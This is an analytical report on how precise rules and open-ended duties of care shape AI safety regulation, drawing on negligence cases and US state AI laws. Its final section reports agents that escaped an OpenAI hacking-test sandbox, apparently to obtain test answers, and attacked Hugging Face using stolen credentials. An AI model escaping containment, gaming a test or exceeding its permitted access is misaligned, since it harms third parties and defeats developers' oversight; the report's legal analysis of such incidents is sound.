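# Vague and Precise Safety Duties: Over-compliance, Gaming and the Regulation of AI

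## What a safety duty has to specify, and how precisely it can do so

A safety duty is a legal obligation to prevent or limit harm to other people. Such duties are found in road traffic law, medicine, pollution control and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. Lawmakers can write them in general words, such as "take reasonable care", tie them to a list of named harms, or set a number, such as a speed limit. The wording matters because people and companies plan around it. A cautious company may respond to a vague duty by spending far more on precaution than the danger warrants, while a company with a precise duty may obey the text without reducing the danger.

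Law teachers often introduce the choice with two accidents at American railway crossings. In the first, Nathan Goodman drove a truck onto a track at five or six miles an hour, and a train hit and killed him. His widow argued that a railway building had hidden the line until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and a jury found for her. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman, Administratrix* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out of the vehicle, though stopping and looking will usually be enough. He accepted that juries generally decide what due care means, but thought courts should lay down the right conduct "once for all" where it is clear.

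Seven years later the Court limited that instruction. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had stopped, looked and listened at a crossing where standing box cars hid the main line. He heard neither bell nor whistle, drove on, and was hit by a passenger train. The lower courts rejected his claim, relying on Goodman. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934), sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether reasonable caution forbade him to go forward on hearing alone. Cardozo observed that getting out to look is an uncommon precaution and often a useless one, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds and may arrive while the driver is climbing back into the seat. He urged particular caution about turning conduct into a rule of law when no experience supports it.

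Holmes's instruction comes close to a precise rule, a legal command whose content is fixed before anyone acts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule as a determinate legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts, and gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example. Cardozo's "reasonable caution" is an open-ended duty, and a judge or jury decides what it requires in each case after the conduct. Even Holmes's instruction is not fully precise, since someone still has to decide whether the driver could "be sure otherwise".

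Legal theorists usually call an open-ended duty a "standard", but Holmes used the same word for the precise stop-and-get-out rule. Engineers and regulators use it for a document in which a standards body sets out how to build, test or manage something. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness requirements under the European Union's AI Act, argues that such documents, written for particular fields, allow regulators to translate legal obligations into measurable criteria. These documents exist largely to specify what a theorist's standard leaves open. To avoid confusion, this report calls the theorist's kind an "open-ended duty" and the engineer's kind a "technical standard".

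### Four things to specify

Harm is the damage itself, such as Goodman's death. A hazard is a source of possible damage, such as a fast train behind an obstructed view. Risk combines how likely the damage is with how bad it would be. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and a cost of 10 million has an expected loss of 10,000 a year. A law can apply to any of the three. A law triggered by harm applies only after someone gets hurt, while one triggered by a hazard can apply to a company that has hurt nobody.

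A safety duty has to specify whom it covers, which harm or hazard counts, what conduct it requires, and what proves a breach. Each of these can be vague or precise independently of the others. The duties in Goodman and Pokora both cover drivers and collisions with trains, but Goodman required the driver to stop and get out, while Pokora required reasonable caution. As a result, breach was decided under Pokora by a jury weighing the circumstances rather than by a judge applying a fixed test.

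Specifying which companies a safety duty covers has not been easy in AI law. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues that defined frontier models as highly capable models that there is good reason to think could have dangerous capabilities. Under that definition, a company must judge how dangerous its model is before it can know whether the law applies to it. Most legislators have preferred a measurable criterion. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 defines frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, partly by the amount of computing used in training.

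A safety duty can define the required conduct as steps to follow or as a result to achieve. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that almost all existing technical standards for AI prescribe steps. It proposes that regulators instead publicly set an acceptable failure rate, as aviation did with its figure of one in a billion, and require developers to show before deployment that a system meets it. No major jurisdiction has done this.

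Two of the three designs come from Colorado laws passed two years apart. The state's 2024 AI act imposed a general duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems. The legislature repealed the act in May 2026, before it had taken effect, and its replacement applies to decisions made from January 2027, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The new act covers automated decisions in listed areas, which National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gives as education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. This list names settings in which a hazard arises, but a list can also name the harms themselves, as Australia's digital duty of care for online platforms does. The third design, a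 threshold, is used in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps by a computer, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

| | General duty: Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | List: Colorado's 2026 act | Threshold: EU AI Act, largest models |
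|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers and business users of AI that is a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. Partly vague | Developers and business users of tools that "materially influence" such decisions. Partly vague | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, by presumption. Precise |
| Which harm or hazard counts | Algorithmic discrimination. Named, with open edges | Decisions in seven listed areas. Mostly precise | "Systemic risk". Vague |
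| What conduct it requires | Reasonable care, with impact assessments and a risk programme. Vague at the core | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of data, human review. Mostly precise | Mostly obligations of care, which companies carry out through internal governance. Vague |
| What proves a breach | A finding, after the event, that care fell short. Vague | A missing notice or late explanation (precise), or a review that was not "meaningful" (vague) | Chiefly a failure of monitoring or documentation, not the occurrence of harm. Mixed |

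The first row of the EU column gives an exact number, but the rows below it use vague terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes most of the Act's extra obligations as duties of care, under which a company guarantees that monitoring exists but not that it will avoid harm. A numerical threshold can therefore trigger an open-ended duty, and anyone who calls such a law "precise" is describing only the threshold.

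Colorado's change was also only partly a move from vague duties to precise ones. Mondaq's *Colorado Hits Reset On AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift to "bright-line rules" from a regime in which companies used written assessments to support their defences. The 30-day deadline fits that description, but the duty to offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" does not, and the attorney general is still writing rules on what makes a review meaningful. The old act was more definite about proof in one respect, because a business user could demonstrate reasonable care by keeping a risk programme in line with a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. This was close to a safe harbour, a stated set of measures that protects a company from a finding of breach, and the new act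 has no equivalent.

### When the content is fixed, and what that costs

The standard economic treatment of the choice between precise rules and open-ended duties is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). Kaplow separates a command's timing from its complexity, two things lawyers tend to conflate. Timing is whether lawmakers decide what the command requires before people act or an adjudicator decides afterwards. Complexity is how many distinctions the command draws. A precise rule can be simple or elaborate, and so can an open-ended duty.

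A rule's complexity is distinct from whether its content is fixed in advance. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates this with three versions of the US rule that retires airline pilots at sixty. The first bars anyone from flying a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third bars pilots who fall into any of the disqualifying combinations in a set of tables covering age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and more. The first and third versions both fix their content in advance, but the third is far more complex. The second reads as the simplest, but a tribunal applying it may have to work through as many facts as the tables contain. A tribunal that looked only at the pilot's age, however, would be applying the same open-ended duty in a very simple way.

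Kaplow argues that precise rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to investigate the problem and decide the answer in advance. Open-ended duties cost more to use, because each person who wants to obey has to work out what the duty means, and each court has to do so again. If writing the rule costs an extra *F*, and interpreting the vague duty costs an extra *c* each of the *n* times the question comes up, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *c* is greater than *F*.

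Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule on testing AI models costs 1,000,000 to write, and that a vague duty costs 50,000 more per case to interpret. The rule saves money once there are more than twenty cases. These can accumulate quickly, because a case here includes any company paying lawyers to tell it what "reasonable" testing means, as well as any lawsuit. Speed limits suit precise rules because millions of drivers face nearly the same question every day. Frontier AI suits them less well on this count because there are few developers and their models differ, though each developer may face the question many times.

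Besides comparing costs, Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law requires when they can find out cheaply how it applies to an act they are considering. If a court settles the meaning of a duty only years later, the duty can guide people only through their guesses about what the court will decide.

Fast technical change alters this calculation because it limits the time in which the *n* cases can arise. Suppose eight cases arise each year in the invented example. The rule then takes two and a half years to pay for itself. If new training methods make it obsolete after two, it has saved 800,000 against a cost of 1,000,000, and the rule has to be drafted again. This calculation omits the damage an obsolete rule does while it stays in force, which may be the larger loss. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, stresses that obsolete rules can stay in force for a long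 time because procedural burdens have made American agencies slow to revise them, a condition known as ossification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any legal definition of frontier AI be open to revision and warns against tying the law to one particular way of using computing power.

Dickinson goes further and argues that new technologies should be governed mainly by general legal principles that courts already apply, such as liability for injury, and that new technology-specific statutes should be rare. The cost argument does not support that conclusion, because it counts against fixing details early, and a new statute can leave the details open, as Colorado's first act did. Technological change also affects open-ended duties. Such a duty normally becomes cheaper to interpret as court decisions accumulate, but a ruling about a 2024 model may be little help with a 2026 one,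 so *c* stays high. Cardozo could send Pokora's case to jurors who knew about driving, but few jurors or judges have comparable experience of training an AI model.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply the trade-off to frontier AI. A regulator could require that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, or require developers to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. The second requirement is clearer and easier to enforce, but it becomes outdated faster. They recommend beginning mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as regulators learn. This sequence follows from the cost argument, but it depends on the regulator having enough staff to supervise closely in the meantime.

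### Catching too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it misses harmful conduct. The age limit for pilots is both, because it grounds healthy sixty-one-year-olds and lets an unfit pilot of fifty-five keep flying. Any cut-off in AI law has the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete, and it describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what anyone can measure. Training compute, for example, is a measurable proxy for the danger lawmakers have in mind.

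Process requirements can fit badly, just as numerical ones can. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* criticises those in the EU AI Act on two grounds: a procedure that suits credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for content moderation on a platform, and the requirements do not cover risks that nobody foresaw in 2024. Kaplow distinguishes how simple a law is from how early its content is set, and much of the misfit that people blame on rules comes from simplicity rather than early drafting. Diver's tables would produce fewer mistakes than the birthday rule but would be hard to use, while an open-ended duty that a court applied by age alone would produce the same mistakes as the birthday rule. Early drafting adds the second problem, that a rule misses risks nobody foresaw when it was written.

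Diver also suggests a way to compare drafts before enacting them. A researcher would ask a sample of the people bound by a rule to apply it to hypothetical situations. The share of answers that match the drafter's intention measures fit with the rule's purpose, agreement among respondents measures clarity, and the time they take measures ease of use. Diver regarded these measures as expensive proxies for those qualities. The exercise would at least be small for a draft AI duty, since only a few dozen compliance teams may have to apply it.

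### Measuring over-compliance and gaming

Over-compliance is extra precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The cost includes useful activity that a company gives up, such as a product it withholds. Suppose each week of testing before release costs a developer 2 million, counting the delay to users. The first week prevents 9 million of expected harm, the second 4 million, the third 1.5 million and the fourth half a million. Testing should stop after two weeks. A developer that tests for four weeks over-complies by two and wastes 2 million, because the last two weeks cost 4 million and prevent 2 million of expected harm.

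Whether a company over-complies depends on how much harm its precautions prevent, not on the wording of the rule, so a company can over-comply by obeying an over-inclusive rule to the letter. The calculation must also include everyone's costs and losses, because a company that fears a large fine may find four weeks of testing worthwhile for itself even if it is excessive once everyone is counted. In practice, researchers seldom know how much harm each level of precaution prevents, so they look for extra precaution that brings no detectable improvement. That method works where injuries are common enough to count. It will be much harder to use on rare AI disasters, because years without an accident are consistent both with wasted precaution and with precaution that worked.

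Gaming means changing conduct, structure or measurements to satisfy or escape the words of a duty while defeating its purpose. Measuring it requires comparing both the quantity in the law and the one lawmakers care about with what they would have been without the duty. Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but cuts it to 0.9 × 10²⁵ to stay under the European threshold, then makes up the difference with better data. Training compute, the quantity in the law, has fallen by a quarter. If independent tests find the model as dangerous as the one originally planned, the whole reduction is gaming; if the danger also fell by a quarter, none of it is. A cluster of models just below a threshold is therefore a reason to test them, but it does not prove gaming.

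An open-ended duty may set no number to stay below, and the corresponding failure is paper compliance, meaning policies, assessments and records that show effort without reducing harm. The same test applies, this time comparing the volume of paperwork with the harm. Paper compliance and over-compliance can occur in the same company. A developer spends too much on precaution but still takes too little if it spends 5 million on assessments nobody acts on and skips a 1 million test that would have prevented 4 million of harm.

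## Duties to take reasonable care, and who decides what they require

"Reasonable care" is the central phrase of negligence, the branch of English and American law that lets people claim money for injuries caused by someone else's carelessness. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused damage by doing so. After a road accident the argument is usually about whether the driver fell short, and the test is what a reasonable person would have done in the driver's place. American judges normally leave that to a jury, as the Supreme Court did in Pokora, while in England a judge nearly always decides alone. When a statute imposes the duty, a regulator or an attorney general forms the first official view of what it requires by choosing whom to pursue. Many of these disputes settle, so often no court rules on the question.

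### How a court fills in the words

A court first asks what the defendant could have foreseen. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester and struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road about a hundred yards away. Witnesses said that balls had been hit into the road perhaps six times in thirty years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could have foreseen another such hit, but held that it had not been careless, because a reasonable person may disregard a very small chance of injury. The Privy Council qualified this in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), where a ship's engineer had let oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Fire was unlikely, but he had no good reason to ignore the risk, because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

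Both decisions compare the risk with the burden of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sunk after the tanker's propeller holed it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours, and someone on board could have raised the alarm in time to save it. Hand called the probability of a breakaway *P*, the gravity of the injury it would cause *L* and the burden of adequate precautions *B*. The owner is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daytime working hours.

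Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tests a model's hacking ability in a closed computing environment. Each year there is a 2% chance that the model escapes and does 50 million of damage, an expected loss of 1 million. Round-the-clock monitoring costs 400,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5%, which reduces the expected loss by 750,000. A developer that omits it is careless under Hand's formula. A second monitoring team would cost another 400,000 but cut the chance only to 0.3%, reducing the expected loss by a further 100,000, so the developer may do without it. Someone who assessed the two teams together would compare a cost of 800,000 with a reduction of 850,000 and wrongly conclude that the duty requires both. Economists therefore apply the formula to each added precaution separately, as with the weeks of testing in the earlier example.

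Applied in this way, reasonable care never requires over-compliance, because the duty ends where further precaution would cost more than it saves. If companies over-comply, the cause must be something other than the duty's content, such as uncertainty about where a court will place that point.

Courts can rarely do this calculation. Hand wrote two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the burden of care is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can ever estimate in numbers, and often they can't estimate even that. A cricket club could count thirty years of hits, but for a rare AI accident, experts might put the chance that a given precaution averts a billion-dollar loss anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. The precaution is then worth between $100,000 and $10 million. If it costs $1 million, the formula makes it compulsory at the higher estimate and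 wasteful at the lower one. American jurors seldom see the formula. The judge asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they may give weight to things the formula leaves out, such as who gains from the risk and who bears it.

Courts can more easily compare a defendant's conduct with industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The crews would have received a storm warning if they had had working radios, but few tug owners supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible. He reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts have the last word on what is required. English courts give more weight to custom in medicine. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is generally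 not negligent. However, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) allows a court to reject a practice that has no logical basis.

Frontier AI resembles the tugs more than the hospitals, because it has a handful of companies, practices only a few years old, and no independent profession that could judge whether those practices are responsible. A court that just followed custom would let the companies set their own duty and would reward them for all being slow to adopt precautions.

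A company's internal rules can also be used as evidence of what reasonable care required. If a developer's rules require a human to watch every test and it leaves some unwatched, a claimant can more easily argue that it was negligent, although American courts generally treat such a lapse as something for the jury to consider, not as automatic proof. Lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend less demanding internal rules.

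Expert witnesses tell the court which precautions existed, what they cost and how well they worked. In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other experts accept it. An engineer explaining how a model got past a particular firewall could meet those conditions. Someone estimating how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe would find it much harder, since nobody knows the error rate of such estimates. The developers also employ many of the people best placed to make them.

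Precedent narrows the duty more slowly than one might expect from Kaplow's argument about falling interpretation costs. In *Qualcast (Wolverhampton) Ltd v Haynes* (1959), molten metal splashed the foot of an experienced foundry worker. His employer kept protective spats in its stores but had never pressed him to wear them. The trial judge thought earlier cases obliged him to find for the worker. The House of Lords disagreed and held that a finding about what was reasonable on one set of facts does not bind a court looking at another. A ruling on one developer's test environment in 2026 would therefore give later judges an example, perhaps an outdated one, but would not bind them.

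Legislation can fix a detail of the duty more firmly than a judge's rule can. Cardozo, who distrusted Holmes's instruction to drivers, had held in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. A precise rule can thus settle one part of what an open-ended duty requires and leave the rest to the jury.

### Two workplace duties that ask for different amounts of care

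The leading interpretation of "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase used in British safety law, comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had been killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Board said that propping up all its roadways would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and must do so before any accident. The employer is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown such disproportion for the roadway where the miner died.

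Under Hand's formula, a precaution that prevents 1 million of expected harm is compulsory if it costs up to 1 million. Under Edwards, the employer must take it even if it costs 2 million, 3 million or more, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has never published a fixed multiple, though it expects a larger one where the risk is greater. The British duty thus deliberately requires some over-compliance. One defence of this is that risk estimates for rare accidents are often too low, so a margin in favour of safety corrects for the error. That defence has some force for AI, where the estimates are poor, but it does not establish how large the margin should be.

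The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the safety of employees and of other people whom the business puts at risk. A breach is a crime even if nobody is hurt, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, which had let legionella bacteria collect in its rooftop cooling system, because passers-by had been exposed to the possibility of danger.

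The American counterpart is the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Since *National Realty and Construction Co. v. OSHRC* (1973), courts have made the government prove that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious injury, and that some feasible step would have eliminated or materially reduced it. This reverses the British burden of proof, under which an employer must persuade the court that there was no better method, even if nobody can point to one.

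Employers also have some warning of what the clause covers, because it is limited to "recognized" hazards. After a killer whale drowned the trainer Dawn Brancheau in 2010, the government cited the marine park company SeaWorld under the clause, and SeaWorld objected that it had no fair notice. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014) a federal appeals court rejected the objection. SeaWorld's own incident reports and training rules showed that it knew of the danger, and it had already begun keeping trainers physically apart from that whale. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought the agency lacked the authority to regulate risks that are part of a spectacle. The majority's reasoning matters more for AI than the dissent does, because frontier developers publish long accounts of what their models might do. A duty based on recognised hazards would cover much of what they describe without a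 legislature having to list it. It would also increase the legal risk to companies of publishing these accounts.

### Fair notice

SeaWorld's objection draws on a constitutional rule called the void-for-vagueness doctrine. It allows American courts to strike down a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or so open-ended that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to laws that restrict speech or carry criminal penalties than to ordinary business regulation.

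The fullest recent application of the vagueness doctrine to technology companies is the Ninth Circuit's March 2026 ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The Act barred online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. It allowed some other uses of data only for a compelling reason in "the best interests of children". Penalties ran up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. The court upheld a preliminary injunction against these restrictions because it found the vagueness challenge likely to succeed, but it did not finally decide the challenge.

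California had offered clear examples of material detriment, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser, but the judges replied that the Act gave no guidance on the difficult cases of sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. Because the Act referred to "a child", a service with millions of young users might also be liable for its effect on any one of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the state's argument that "reason to know" protected companies that were unaware of any harm, holding that a company cannot know whether it is causing material detriment until it knows what the term covers.

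The judges' treatment of "best interests" bears most directly on general safety duties. Family courts have used the phrase for generations, and the judges accepted that it is clear enough there. But a custody judge considers one child, with a full record of the child's circumstances, whereas the Act required a company to decide in advance what was good for every child who might use its service. A phrase that is clear enough when a court applies it to known facts after the event may give a company too little notice when the company has to apply it beforehand to a whole population.

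xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the fair-notice objection into AI law in 2026 with *xAI v. Weiser*, a suit against Colorado's attorney general over the state's 2024 act and its duty of reasonable care. In May the legislature repealed the duty under attack. NetChoice would have given xAI limited help. The California clauses left the harm itself undefined, whereas Colorado's act named the harm, unlawful discrimination, which courts have been interpreting for decades, and left open chiefly how much care a company had to take. The same California statute contained a duty of that second kind, requiring businesses to estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty" appropriate to the risks. The trial court had found the vagueness challenge to that duty unlikely to succeed, even as it blocked the clauses on detriment.

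Defenders of open-ended duties answer that the law has always used such words. The classic statement is from Holmes in *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case, where he wrote that people's fates often depend on estimating a matter of degree as a jury will later estimate it. A driver, for example, can go to prison for misjudging what counts as reckless. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision for vagueness because it made judges assess the risk in an imagined, typical version of a crime. But the Court said it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct.

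The reply is strong for a duty with a defined harm that a court applies to something a company actually did. It is weaker where an official can impose penalties for a danger that has not materialised and that nobody can yet describe well. In negligence cases, courts award compensation for an injury that has happened, so they can work back from a known accident. Under a duty to prevent "unreasonable risk" from AI models, a company has to identify the accident before it happens. A drafter worried about vagueness would therefore do more good by defining the harm than by defining reasonable care.

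### The duty in AI legislation

California's SB 1047 of 2024 followed roughly that plan. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and it defined "critical harm" by examples such as mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", but the bill's sponsor softened this in August 2024 after industry objected.

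The final text also listed factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these was conclusive. The bill thus applied the approach of *The T.J. Hooper* to AI, treating custom and internal rules as evidence and leaving the decision to the court.

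Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and set up a working group to study AI governance, as the law firm Jenner & Block recounts in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, not that its wording was vague. The successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a general duty of care. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

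New York took a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments deleted the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The ban was stricter than a duty of care. Even a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, and so met a duty of care, could not have released a model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

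Colorado's duty of reasonable care lasted longest on paper. The 2024 act covered "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, which is ordinary negligence wording applied to a specific harm. Under its replacement, SB 26-189, a company that sends every notice on time no longer breaches the act merely because its carelessness lets its system discriminate, although general anti-discrimination law still applies.

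A draft US Senate bill, reported in September 2026, also contains a duty of care. Neither that draft nor the state duties that went further have come into force, so no judge has had to decide what reasonable care meant under any of them. Lawyers advising a frontier developer can rely only on general law.

### California v. OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, under general law over its testing practices. In July, AI agents, software that carries out tasks with limited human direction, had escaped an environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said that its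 AI got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. Xinhua reported that OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, though the two companies may have been referring to different customers. In an August report, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems.

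California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI failed to act on what it knew. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

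The complaint also describes later discoveries, including intrusions into code databases and foreign government systems holding health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* that the figure of 80 comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

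These points would fit a negligence case, but the state brought two other claims. One is a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the community shares, such as clean water or a clear road. The state probably chose these claims because negligence compensates a party for damage, and the main victim here was Hugging Face. With them, the state can seek penalties and a court order against future conduct without proving an injury of its own.

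Both claims are as open-ended as reasonable care. California courts disagree about how to test whether a practice is "unfair" to consumers. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy expressed in a statute. Nuisance involves a similar weighing, and IBTimes UK reports the state's argument that unsafe testing is worth less to society than the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online. This is close to Hand's comparison, and its inputs are just as hard to estimate. A developer tests a model without its usual safeguards partly to learn what it could do if someone else removed them. The burden of a precaution therefore includes any safety knowledge the developer loses by taking it. If stronger isolation would have contained the agents and still allowed the tests, that burden is small and the state's case is much stronger.

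OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. California's evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The state can still try to use OpenAI's changes for other purposes, such as showing that better isolation was feasible.

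The deception part of the case requires less judgment from the court. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A judge can compare that assurance with the record without deciding how much oversight would have been reasonable. A company that describes its precautions in detail gives enforcers a fairly precise standard to hold it to, and it could reduce this legal risk by promising less.

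The penalty is also open-ended, although the statute gives a number, because the total depends on what counts as one violation. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $400,000. If every agent in the July attack counts separately, it is $3.5 million. Counting misleading statements by the number of people they reached could produce far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a sum based on the number of individual communications. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

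The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provision, not SB 53, the state's own frontier AI law. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaches almost any other law. But it is uncertain whether SB 53 covers the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to evade the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only where the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To cover the attack clearly, lawmakers writing in 2025 would have had to predict that test agents would escape and carry one out.

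SB 53's duties to publish and follow a safety framework do not depend on that definition. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said the company would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company had earlier described the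 attack as a "warning shot".

Pusateri's remark about other labs is an argument from custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* indicates its limits. If every developer has trouble containing its agents, containment may be hard, or the whole industry may have been slow to take precautions. The remark also helps the state on foreseeability, since OpenAI could expect a problem that every lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

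Other claimants have asked for different things under similarly general legal language. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI over ChatGPT did include negligence, which accounts for two of its ten counts, along with two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Four days before California's suit, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants adequate safeguards and monitoring, but Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists and that the companies "must be stopped".

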